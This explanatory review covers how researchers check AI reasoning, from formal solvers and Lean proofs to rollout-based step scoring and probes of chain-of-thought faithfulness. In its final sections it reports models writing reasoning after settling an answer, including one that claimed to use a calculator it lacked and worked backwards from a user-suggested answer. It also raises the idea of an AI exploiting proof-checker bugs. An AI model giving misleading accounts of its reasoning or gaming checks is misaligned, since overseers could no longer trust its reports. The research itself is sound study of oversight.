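The human solutions cited their premises, but most reasoning text doesn't. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find the premises each step needs. In its main example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies in 2023. One step in the reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18. This follows from his birth year only after the system adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the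 current year minus the birth year.

VeriCoT labels a failed step as untranslatable, contradictory (earlier statements rule it out) or ungrounded (the system can't find premises that entail it). Feng and colleagues write that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premise about ages, but it wouldn't, because an age of 14 satisfies both. The step is ungrounded by their own definitions. A reader can easily miss this distinction, but a solver would draw it correctly.

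They tested the system on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax-law questions (SARA). A text passed only if every step in it passed. The last column of the table follows from their other figures.

| Questions | Texts that passed | Correct answers, all texts | Correct answers, passed texts | Correct answers, failed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
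| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

On the logic puzzles, a pass was strong evidence that the answer was right. On the biomedical questions, a pass made almost no difference to how likely the answer was to be right, and three-quarters of the texts failed. Most of the failed texts still led to correct answers, so a failure is a poor reason to reject an answer, though this doesn't show that the steps in those texts were valid.

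When Feng and colleagues stopped the system from adding premises, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%, because almost every text relied on something it did not state. A pass therefore means that the steps follow from a set of premises, some of which a language model supplied. The solver doesn't check whether those premises are true, so it would accept "the sky is purple" as a premise. An LLM judge rated 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable on the tax questions and 93% on the biomedical ones. The system also lists the premises it adds, so a person can inspect them.

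*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still writing. If a step scores too low, the model receives a report of the error and rewrites the step. In tests with seven models and eight sets of problems, this usually reduced the share of steps that failed the check. For Gemini-2.5 on one set of logic problems, the share fell from 76% to 28%. Some reduction was expected because the system rejects failing steps and makes the model rewrite them.

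Final-answer accuracy is a more independent measure, and it gave mixed results. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. But on LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension problems, its accuracy fell from 62% to 55% even though its share of failed steps fell from 46% to 16%. Gemini-2.5's share of failed steps rose on three of the eight sets, including from 55% to 68% on the tax-law questions.

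The share of failed steps is also a bad way to compare models. On puzzles about invented categories, 64% of Gemini-2.5's steps failed before the system intervened, yet 99% of its answers were correct. Only 19% of steps failed for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, but it got 68% of the answers right. Gemini may have left more unstated in its steps, or they may have been harder to translate into formal logic. On another set, one Qwen model gave answers without any steps, and Hu and colleagues scored it as 100% unverified.

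### Proof assistants

In mathematics, people can go further and write a whole proof in a formal language, which software called a proof assistant checks down to the axioms. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

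A Lean proof begins with a goal and a list of hypotheses. Instructions called tactics change the goal or the hypotheses until nothing remains to prove. In the monitor example, the goal would be Discounted(LG34). Applying the rule about lab monitors replaces this goal with LabMonitor(LG34), which is already a hypothesis, so the proof is complete.

Whether a tactic works depends on the state of the proof at that point. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a true mathematical statement can be useless for the current goal, while a terse tactic can be valid with almost no explanation. A reader who judges a line by how convincing it looks could get both cases wrong.

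Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that proofs for human readers skip steps that seem obvious, while Lean requires every step. Some of the AI solutions in the First Proof project described their hardest step as "standard" without proving it, but a formal proof must include that step. Supplying every step used to take an enormous amount of work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI systems produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

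Researchers also use Lean to check informal mathematics one step at a time. In *Safe* (2025), a language model writes a formal statement of what would make a step correct, and an automatic prover tries to prove it. The step gets one of four labels, depending on whether the translation and the proof succeed. If the prover fails, the step may still be correct, because the prover may not be strong enough to find a proof.

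*StepProof* (Hu and Grechuk, 2025) checks proofs sentence by sentence. Small manual changes to the proofs' wording improved its results, so the outcome depended partly on how the argument was worded. *LeanPRM* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by having a model write the formal and informal versions together, with one plain mathematical explanation for each small Lean step. If Lean rejects the proof because a step is false or unjustified, the first failing step becomes an example of a reasoning error. This provides step labels without human labellers, as long as each explanation matches its code.

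### Proofs that Lean checked before people understood them

In 2026, AI systems produced several major proofs that mathematicians could verify before anyone had followed the arguments. One concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is similar to the determinant. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant remains fairly easy to compute as the matrix grows, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent does not. This conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP.

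Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) says that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) additions and multiplications, where Ω allows for a constant factor. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, which equals exp(k log n), so no method can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of these operations.

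Anthropic's model wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that, according to the accompanying notes, no human mathematician had checked the proof. Both companies' proofs came with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them well beyond what mathematicians normally expect of a journal paper.

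The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, three days earlier, gave readers even less to judge. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had found it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper, and released the proof only as Lean code. The code was 17 million lines long, so nobody could have accepted the proof on the grounds that its argument seemed convincing.

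Other people tested the proof. On the day of the release, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. They also looked forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas.

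The third case is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof was among OpenAI's results in October. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found much of the paper unclear and called its central construction "some alien craziness". Moshkovitz was criticising the writing and did not say that the proof was wrong. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the result had a Lean certificate. The paper would not have been published if it had needed to make sense to an expert at first reading.

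The record of such proofs is good so far, but the numbers are small. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and a sign error led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code. If Lean code made no difference, three random retractions would all be of papers without it about one time in six. A better reason for confidence is that a formal proof would not compile if a sign error invalidated one of its steps.

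Lean can have bugs too. Aaronson mentions that past faults in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs, made it possible to prove that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such faults. For the Riemann proof, volunteers guarded against this by running several checkers written by different people. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

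### Deciding what the formal statement means

A formal check establishes that a proof supports the formal statement, but someone has to decide whether that statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. It gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

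People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally describes objects that can't exist, then "every such object has property P" is true whatever P is, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Contradictory premises cause the same problem, but it is harder to spot in a definition.

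Checking a formal statement can take a few minutes or a great deal of work. The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. People needed to judge only the statement and its definitions, not the 17 million lines of proof. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem that another AI system formalised in 2026, is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

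Lean code that accompanies a paper may not state the paper's main result. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

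Step-by-step checking needs a correct translation for every step. Ansari and Liza checked 50 translations of steps that had passed the solver and judged 46 faithful (92%, 95% confidence interval about 81% to 97%). Three of the other four were stronger than the original. For example, a translation can turn "A or B, possibly both" into "A or B, but not both". If the stronger claim follows from the premises, the original does too, so this doesn't let a bad step pass. It can still cause an error if a later step uses the stronger version as a premise. The fourth translation treated a category as an individual thing, which could have let a bad step pass.

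At that rate, if errors were independent, all the steps in a ten-step text would be translated faithfully only 43% of the time. The audit covered short logic problems with a ready-made formal vocabulary, and free-form reasoning is probably harder to translate.

Some systems also try to automate this judgement. *HERMES* (2025) accepts a Lean translation of a step if it compiles and if a language model rates it as equivalent to the original once it has been translated back into ordinary language. This should catch gross errors. But a model might well translate the faulty Fermat statement back as "Fermat's Last Theorem", which would hide the mistake about zero. The LLM judge then has the same weakness as a human reader, who may see the familiar theorem instead of what is in the code.

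Researchers still rely on people for the final test. *LeanSide* (2026), which checks students' proofs, had experts review 137 proofs and the Lean code generated from them. The experts assessed separately whether the code preserved what the student had written and whether the system's verdict was right. A verdict can be right even when the translation is wrong, because a system may mistranslate an invalid step into a different false statement and reject that instead.

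### Reasoning that doesn't aim at proof

Entailment is a very demanding standard outside mathematics and logic. A doctor may infer from a cough, a fever and an X-ray that a patient probably has pneumonia. A solver checking whether the findings entail pneumonia would find a case where something else caused them, so the step would fail even if the medical judgement was good. The doctor could restate the inference as a calculation of probabilities, which a program can check, but the probabilities would have to come from studies of patients.

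Formal checking is similarly limited for moral reasoning. In the earlier example of the man cutting the lock off his neighbour's bicycle, if the argument left out that the neighbour had not agreed, a solver would detect the gap. This would be useful, because crowd workers often missed such omissions. But the solver couldn't determine whether the neighbour had agreed, or whether taking property without agreement is always wrong.

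Much of a model's working, such as "Let me try small cases first", also contains no claim that a solver could check. The Lean proofs of 2026 avoid this problem because Lean checked only the finished proofs, not the false starts and changes of plan that led to them.

A formal check also does not test whether a model used the steps it wrote. As described earlier, some models wrote correct self-checks and then ignored them. A formal check would pass those self-checks.

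Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, train models to reason by writing formal programs, sending them to the Z3 solver and revising them in response to its output. They caution that success with the solver doesn't guarantee that the program translates the problem faithfully. It also doesn't guarantee that the final answer depends on the solver's output. A researcher could test this dependence by altering the output and seeing whether the answer changes.

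## Scoring a step by what it changes

A researcher can measure how a step affects a model's answer without judging whether the step makes sense. The researcher stops the model just before the step, lets it finish the problem many times, and counts how often it reaches a chosen answer. Each completion is called a rollout. The researcher then does the same from just after the step, and the difference between the two counts is the step's effect.

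*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) uses rollouts to compare how important steps look with how much they affect the outcome. In one example, a model working on a competition geometry problem wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and, much later, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The two self-checks looked alike, but the first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second uncovered a wrong sign in one point's coordinates and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

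### Value and advantage

Let s be the question plus everything the model has written so far, and let a be the next step. Then:

- V(s), the value, is the probability of the chosen outcome when the model continues from s.
- Q(s, a) is the same probability when the model continues from s followed by a.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the step.

For the second self-check, V is 0.52, Q is 0.94 and the advantage is 0.42. V averages over everything the model might write next, so the advantage compares a step with the model's usual behaviour at that point.

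The chosen outcome can be the correct answer or the answer the model originally gave. Suppose the model only ever gives one of two answers to the question about a price that falls by 10% and then rises by 10%. Its chance of answering correctly drops from 70% to 10% after it writes "So the price returns to the start". If the model went on to give the wrong answer, the step has an advantage of −0.6 for the correct answer and +0.6 for the model's own answer. Someone who wants to improve the model needs the first figure, while someone who wants to know what led to this particular answer needs the second. Du and colleagues mostly use the second, which they call self-advantage.

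The value after one step is also the value before the next, so the advantages of all the steps add up to the total change in value from start to finish. If a model already has a 95% chance of giving its final answer before it writes anything, all its steps together can add at most five percentage points.

### Why single steps are hard to measure

If 26 of 50 rollouts reach the chosen outcome, the estimated value is 0.52. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.07 when p is near 0.5 and n is 50. An advantage is the difference between two estimates, so its standard error is about 0.07 × √2, or 0.10. A real effect of 0.1 is therefore no larger than the typical error. If a response had 100 steps and none of them had any effect, about six would still appear to change the probability by 0.2 or more.

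More rollouts would help, but they take a lot of compute. Du and colleagues calculate that detecting a change of 0.1 with reasonable reliability would require about 392 rollouts at each point, or nearly 40,000 for a response with 100 steps.

They get around this by assuming that the value stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. A program finds the set of level stretches that best fits the counts, with a penalty for each jump. The researchers set the penalty so that the program would find a jump in at most 2% of simulated responses that had none. The program then pools the rollouts within each stretch. With 25 steps on each side of a jump, it compares 1,250 rollouts with another 1,250, and the standard error of the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.02.

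A step counts as consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the value by more than 0.1 and the jump can be traced to that step alone from the data. The program found 17,310 jumps, of which 7,563 met both conditions. To check the results, the researchers split the rollouts in half and repeated the analysis. Between 97% and 99% of the steps identified with one half held up in the other. When they tested each step separately instead, only 10–36% did.

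The method misses many moderate effects. In simulations it found about three-quarters of jumps of 0.2, but only about half of those of 0.15. It also handles gradual change badly. When the value climbed steadily over five steps, the method credited a single step in 81% of simulations. The researchers found signs of gradual change in 4–13% of real responses.

### Predicting which steps matter

Du and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 180 mathematics problems ten times, and the researchers split the responses into steps at blank lines. For the smallest model, about 2% of steps were consequential. The share was about 0.5% when the same model ran in thinking mode, which produces much longer text. Many of the other steps may also have had effects that were too small or too gradual for the method to assign to them.

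The researchers then asked four Qwen models to judge how important each step was, showing them the question, the correct answer and the whole response. They scored each judge on how well it ranked consequential steps above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate the best realistic score, called the noise ceiling, the researchers used half of the rollouts to predict labels from the other half, which gave about 0.6. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. On a separate set of competition problems, it scored a sixth of the ceiling.

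Larger judges did better, so a frontier model might improve on these results. The judges also had no information about which model wrote the text. An advantage depends on what that model would otherwise have done, so a judge has to estimate how capable the model is.

Training can supply this knowledge. The researchers trained the same four models on rollout results and called the trained models critics. The table shows how often the critics were right about the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, on problems from the same sources as their training data.

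| Response ended in | Chance | Trained critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 2% | 8–16% | 72% |
| Incorrect answer | about 2% | 55–60% | about 61% |

The critics almost reached the ceiling on incorrect responses but did poorly on correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to recognise than the steps that lead to a solution. Another explanation they offer is that the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the one that states the final answer, and a critic can learn to look for that step without understanding the mathematics.

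The pattern also depends on which answer is used to measure advantage. When the researchers used the correct answer instead of the model's own, the critics did worse overall, but compared with chance they did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones. So the results don't show that correct reasoning is harder to read in general.

The study tested no human readers. They would probably struggle too, since people did little better than chance in Levy and colleagues' sentence-removal test.

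### Using rollouts to label steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) were already using rollouts to produce training labels in *Math-Shepherd*. They wanted to train a process reward model without paying people to label steps. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they had a second model, the completer, finish each partial solution eight times. Their "hard" label counts a step as good if at least one completion is correct, and their "soft" label is the proportion of correct completions.

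Using the resulting reward model to choose among 256 attempts per problem gave one DeepSeek model an accuracy of 93.3% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote.

Du and colleagues describe this potential as mathematically equivalent to advantage, but the labels estimate Q, the chance of success after a step, rather than how much the step changed that chance. Suppose a model would succeed 90% of the time before a careless step and 60% after it. The step's advantage is −0.3, but its hard label will almost certainly be "good", because the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁸, or more than 99.9%.

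Extra completions can make hard labels worse, because a step passes if even one completion succeeds. A step that leaves the model with only a 10% chance of success has a 57% chance of passing with eight completions and a 97% chance with 32. When Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own marks on 160 steps, agreement was 86% with four completions per step and fell as they added more.

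One of their examples shows that an invalid step can get a high score. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution that the reward model selected gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between terms. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, but the model scored the step 0.85 out of 1. The mistake need not affect the answer, because the two sums are equal only if the seventh term, 18 + 6d, is zero. That makes d equal to −3 whatever the first six terms add up to. The high score was therefore reasonable as a prediction that the solution would succeed, but not as a judgement of whether the step was correct.

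Later studies found more disagreement with human labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that hard labels matched the human labels in PRM800K on only 61–67% of steps, depending on which of seven models produced the rollouts. Some models recovered from invalid steps, and some failed after valid ones. Agreement rose to 67–71% when an LLM judge discounted completions that had succeeded by correcting the step in question. PRM800K contains mistakes too, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels. *Athena* (2025) keeps a label only if a strong completer and a weak one agree on it.

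Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on three kinds of labels. They tested the models on finding the first error in a solution from ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight attempts at a problem.

| Source of labels | Number of samples | Score for finding errors | Accuracy of chosen attempts |
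|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were much better for finding errors, despite being far fewer. The order was reversed for choosing attempts, but those differences were small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rollout labels train a model to predict future success, a different task from checking the current step.

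### Comparing a step with its alternatives

A step can be vital and still have almost no advantage if the model nearly always writes it. Suppose a model writes a certain step 90% of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time. When it writes something else, it succeeds only 30% of the time. The value before the step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, so the advantage is just 0.05, although the step is 0.5 better than the alternatives. Du and colleagues prove the general relation. If the model writes step a with probability π,

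effect compared with other steps = A(s, a) ÷ (1 − π)

which here gives 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure something close to this second quantity. They studied 20 responses from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and produced 100 rollouts at each sentence. Their "resampling importance" compares the model's answers when the sentence is kept with its answers when it writes a new sentence at that point. "Counterfactual importance" makes the same comparison but leaves out rollouts in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say a step matters, but it is harder to estimate. If the model writes much the same thing 90% of the time, 100 rollouts contain only about ten real alternatives. The result also depends on how similar two sentences must be to count as having the same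 meaning.

Both measures compare the whole range of answers using KL divergence, which grows as two probability distributions move apart. Du and colleagues object that this can count changes that don't affect the answer of interest. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 19, half the time, and a sentence reduces its chance of answering 20 from 40% to 10% while raising its chance of answering 18 from 10% to 40%. The KL divergence is about 0.42, but the advantage for the correct answer is zero. Bogdan and colleagues' measures are better suited to detecting whether a sentence changed anything at all.

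A step's score also depends on how researchers obtain the answers. In one of Bogdan and colleagues' examples, a model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by reasoning that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three bits. In its 13th sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of getting the right answer rises sharply.

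Some researchers measure a sentence's effect by interrupting the model and making it answer immediately. This test misses the effect of the 13th sentence, because the model has planned the conversion but hasn't done it yet. Across the 20 responses, calculations had the largest effects when the model had to answer immediately. Plans and expressions of doubt mattered more when it could continue. These results are compatible because a plan can determine which calculation the model does, and that calculation then supplies the number.

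Replacing a sentence once may also understate its importance, because the model can return to the same idea later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore measures the effect of keeping the idea out of the whole text, and counts how many times researchers have to intervene to do so.

### Changing the numbers in a step

In the test described earlier, Zhao and colleagues, a team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, alter the numbers in a step, with the earlier steps either intact or also altered. They add or subtract up to 3 from each number, or delete the step if it has no numbers, and then demand an immediate answer. The score is the average size of the two effects on the model's confidence in its original answer:

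score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

The first effect identifies steps the model needs. The second identifies steps that can lead it to the answer without the earlier ones, which matters because reasoning text often repeats itself. The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps were decorative, about half the figure given earlier for Qwen3.6-35B. Quanta Magazine reported the finding as 30% to 60% of steps having "minimal causal impact".

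These percentages don't conflict with the 2% of steps that Du and colleagues found consequential. An effect of 0.05 would be too large for a step to count as decorative in one study and too small for it to count as consequential in the other. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of one small model's steps scored above 0.3.

Demanding an immediate answer probably makes some plans look decorative, for the reason the binary example shows. Zhao and colleagues also removed many steps at once from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning. The model kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly as they deleted the highest-scoring ones. So the model did not need the low-scoring steps once the rest of the text existed, though it may have needed some of them to write the rest. High-scoring steps tend to come later, and a model that can already read the result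 of a calculation no longer needs the plan that led to it.

The researchers then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of these shortened texts. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average reasoning length fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the figures give 33%. Either way, some of what the model normally wrote was evidently unnecessary for that accuracy.

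### Why advantage cannot stand in for validity

A logically necessary step can have zero advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression built from "and", "or" and "not". The model has to work out the parts before the whole, and a wrong value for one part could make the answer wrong. But if the model always reaches the right answer from every point in the text, the value stays at 1 and no step can raise it. They don't consider this a flaw, because advantage is meant to show where the outcome changed, but it would be a serious flaw in a method for deciding which steps a proof can leave out.

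An invalid step can have a large positive advantage. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and writes "Cancel the 6s to get 1/4." Cancelling digits is not a valid method, since it would also turn 13/34 into 1/4. But here it gives the right answer, so the step could raise the chance of success to nearly 100%. A valid step can have a negative advantage if it starts a method that the model usually fails to complete.

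Such cases matter most when developers use these scores in training. Rewarding a model for steps that lead to correct answers does not discourage the false cancellation unless the training also includes problems where the trick fails, whereas a validity check would reject the step every time.

### The same step in a different model

The advantage of a step depends on the model that continues from it and on the difficulty of the problem. A hint that lets a weak model solve a problem may have no advantage for a strong model that would have solved it anyway. In Du and colleagues' experiments, responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH problems did so less often.

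More capable models were also more often likely to succeed from the first step. In 25% of the smallest model's responses, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer at every point, from the first step onwards. The share was 39% for the largest model, and it rose from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used thinking mode. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the models had effectively solved more of the problems before they began to respond.

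That conclusion goes further than the data. A rollout from the start of a response includes all the reasoning the model then writes. Before starting a problem, someone good at long division already has a high chance of getting it right, but may still need to write out the working. Similarly, a high starting value shows that a model reliably succeeds when it can write out its reasoning, but doesn't show that it could succeed without doing so. Making the model answer immediately would help to show whether it could. If it fails, it needs the written reasoning, even if no single step has much of an advantage.

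The same caution applies to an experiment on hints. The researchers gave the smallest model, in thinking mode, 100 posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. The online community had strongly agreed that each poster was in the wrong. Without a hint, the model sided with the poster in 37% of cases, and 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, the model sided with the poster in 95% of cases, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. The share of responses with a consequential step also fell in cases where the model had sided with the poster even without the hint.

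With the hint, the responses still weighed arguments on both sides, so a reader could easily have taken them for real deliberation. The rollouts show that the outcome was usually close to settled before the model wrote those arguments, but they leave open whether the model could have given the same answer without writing them.

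## Comparing the text with the model's internal computation

Researchers can compare a model's written reasoning with its internal computation to find out whether it already had its answer before it wrote the reasoning. By this standard, a written step is part of the model's reasoning if researchers can find the corresponding computation in the model as it writes the step. In the triangle problem, "the square root of 169 is 13" would count if the model worked out the 13 at that point, but not if it already had its answer of 30 cm and was only writing steps that lead to it.

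As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as the model's answer. They can also use circuit tracing, which follows how some internal patterns lead to others and eventually to the next word.

### How early the answer can be read

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond is a harder subset of the specialist questions that skilled outsiders got wrong.

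Reading a long text this way required a new kind of probe. A probe that used a single token predicted R1's choices on MMLU 32% of the time, averaged over all points in the text, barely better than chance. The new probe, which could weigh all the tokens so far, was right 88% of the time.

The researchers compared this probe with two other methods. In one, they interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. In the other, a second model read the text so far and named the option the first model was heading for, or declined to name one if the text gave no clear sign.

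On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were much more accurate than the second model early in the text. The probe did much better than chance even before R1 had finished reading the question. On GPQA, the three methods improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure the gap between two methods as the difference between the rates at which their accuracy rises over the text. For R1, the gap between the probe and the second model was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two datasets differed much less for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

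They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of an answer but the text doesn't reveal it. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

"Performative" may be too strong a word for this. Someone who strongly suspects an answer and then checks the alternatives would produce the same pattern, and checking can change the answer. In a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rules. R1 then identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

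Such changes of direction occurred 2.0 times per 100 steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5 in other responses. This twofold difference doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence. The changes in the text also didn't reliably come just before or after changes in the probe's confidence.

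Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy. Even on GPQA's harder questions, R1 wrote much of its text after its answer was largely predictable.

A probe could in principle work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on random labels, and it scored no better than chance. But nothing learned from random labels would help on new questions, so that probe would have failed even if probes can work out answers themselves. The forced answers are better evidence because they come from the model itself.

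### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what it does. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models that answered yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activations just before each model began its reasoning, then subtracted the average for questions it went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes":

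w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The resulting direction, w, serves as a probe. The further an activation points along w, the more strongly it suggests a "yes". On three of the four tasks, the probe's chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case was usually above 90%. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, it was between 69% and 88%.

The researchers then added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, pushing the model towards "yes" made it write that Messi was a basketball player, which supported the new answer. In other cases, the model gave true premises followed by a conclusion that didn't fit them.

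This shows that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the model had chosen its answer in advance. The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have changed that answer directly. They also think the direction represents general ideas, such as implausibility, rather than a stored answer. A misleading argument could often change the answer, so it was not fixed. Such arguments changed the answer more than half the time on questions about anachronisms, where the models hardly needed their reasoning.

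In the one reasoning model tested, the probe had some success, but pushing the model's activations had little effect. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) had more success with reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. Pushing along a direction found before the text began changed some of these decisions, while an unrelated true-or-false direction changed none.

### Tracing a sum

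Circuit tracing can reveal steps that nobody specified in advance, whereas researchers use a probe to test for something they have already chosen. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. To make parts of the network easier to read, they trained a substitute for those parts made up of 30 million "features". Each feature is active only in certain contexts, and people name it by looking at texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features activated which others and remove the links that matter least.

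When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other handles only the last digits, using the memorised fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. This was partly right, because the model does use the sum of 6 and 9, but the graph shows it using an estimate instead of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

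The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the example doesn't show that steps written before an answer are equally inaccurate. If the model had written "carry the 1" first, it could have used those words to work out the answer.

The researchers also traced a few steps before the answer. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model finding the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no calculation. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match it.

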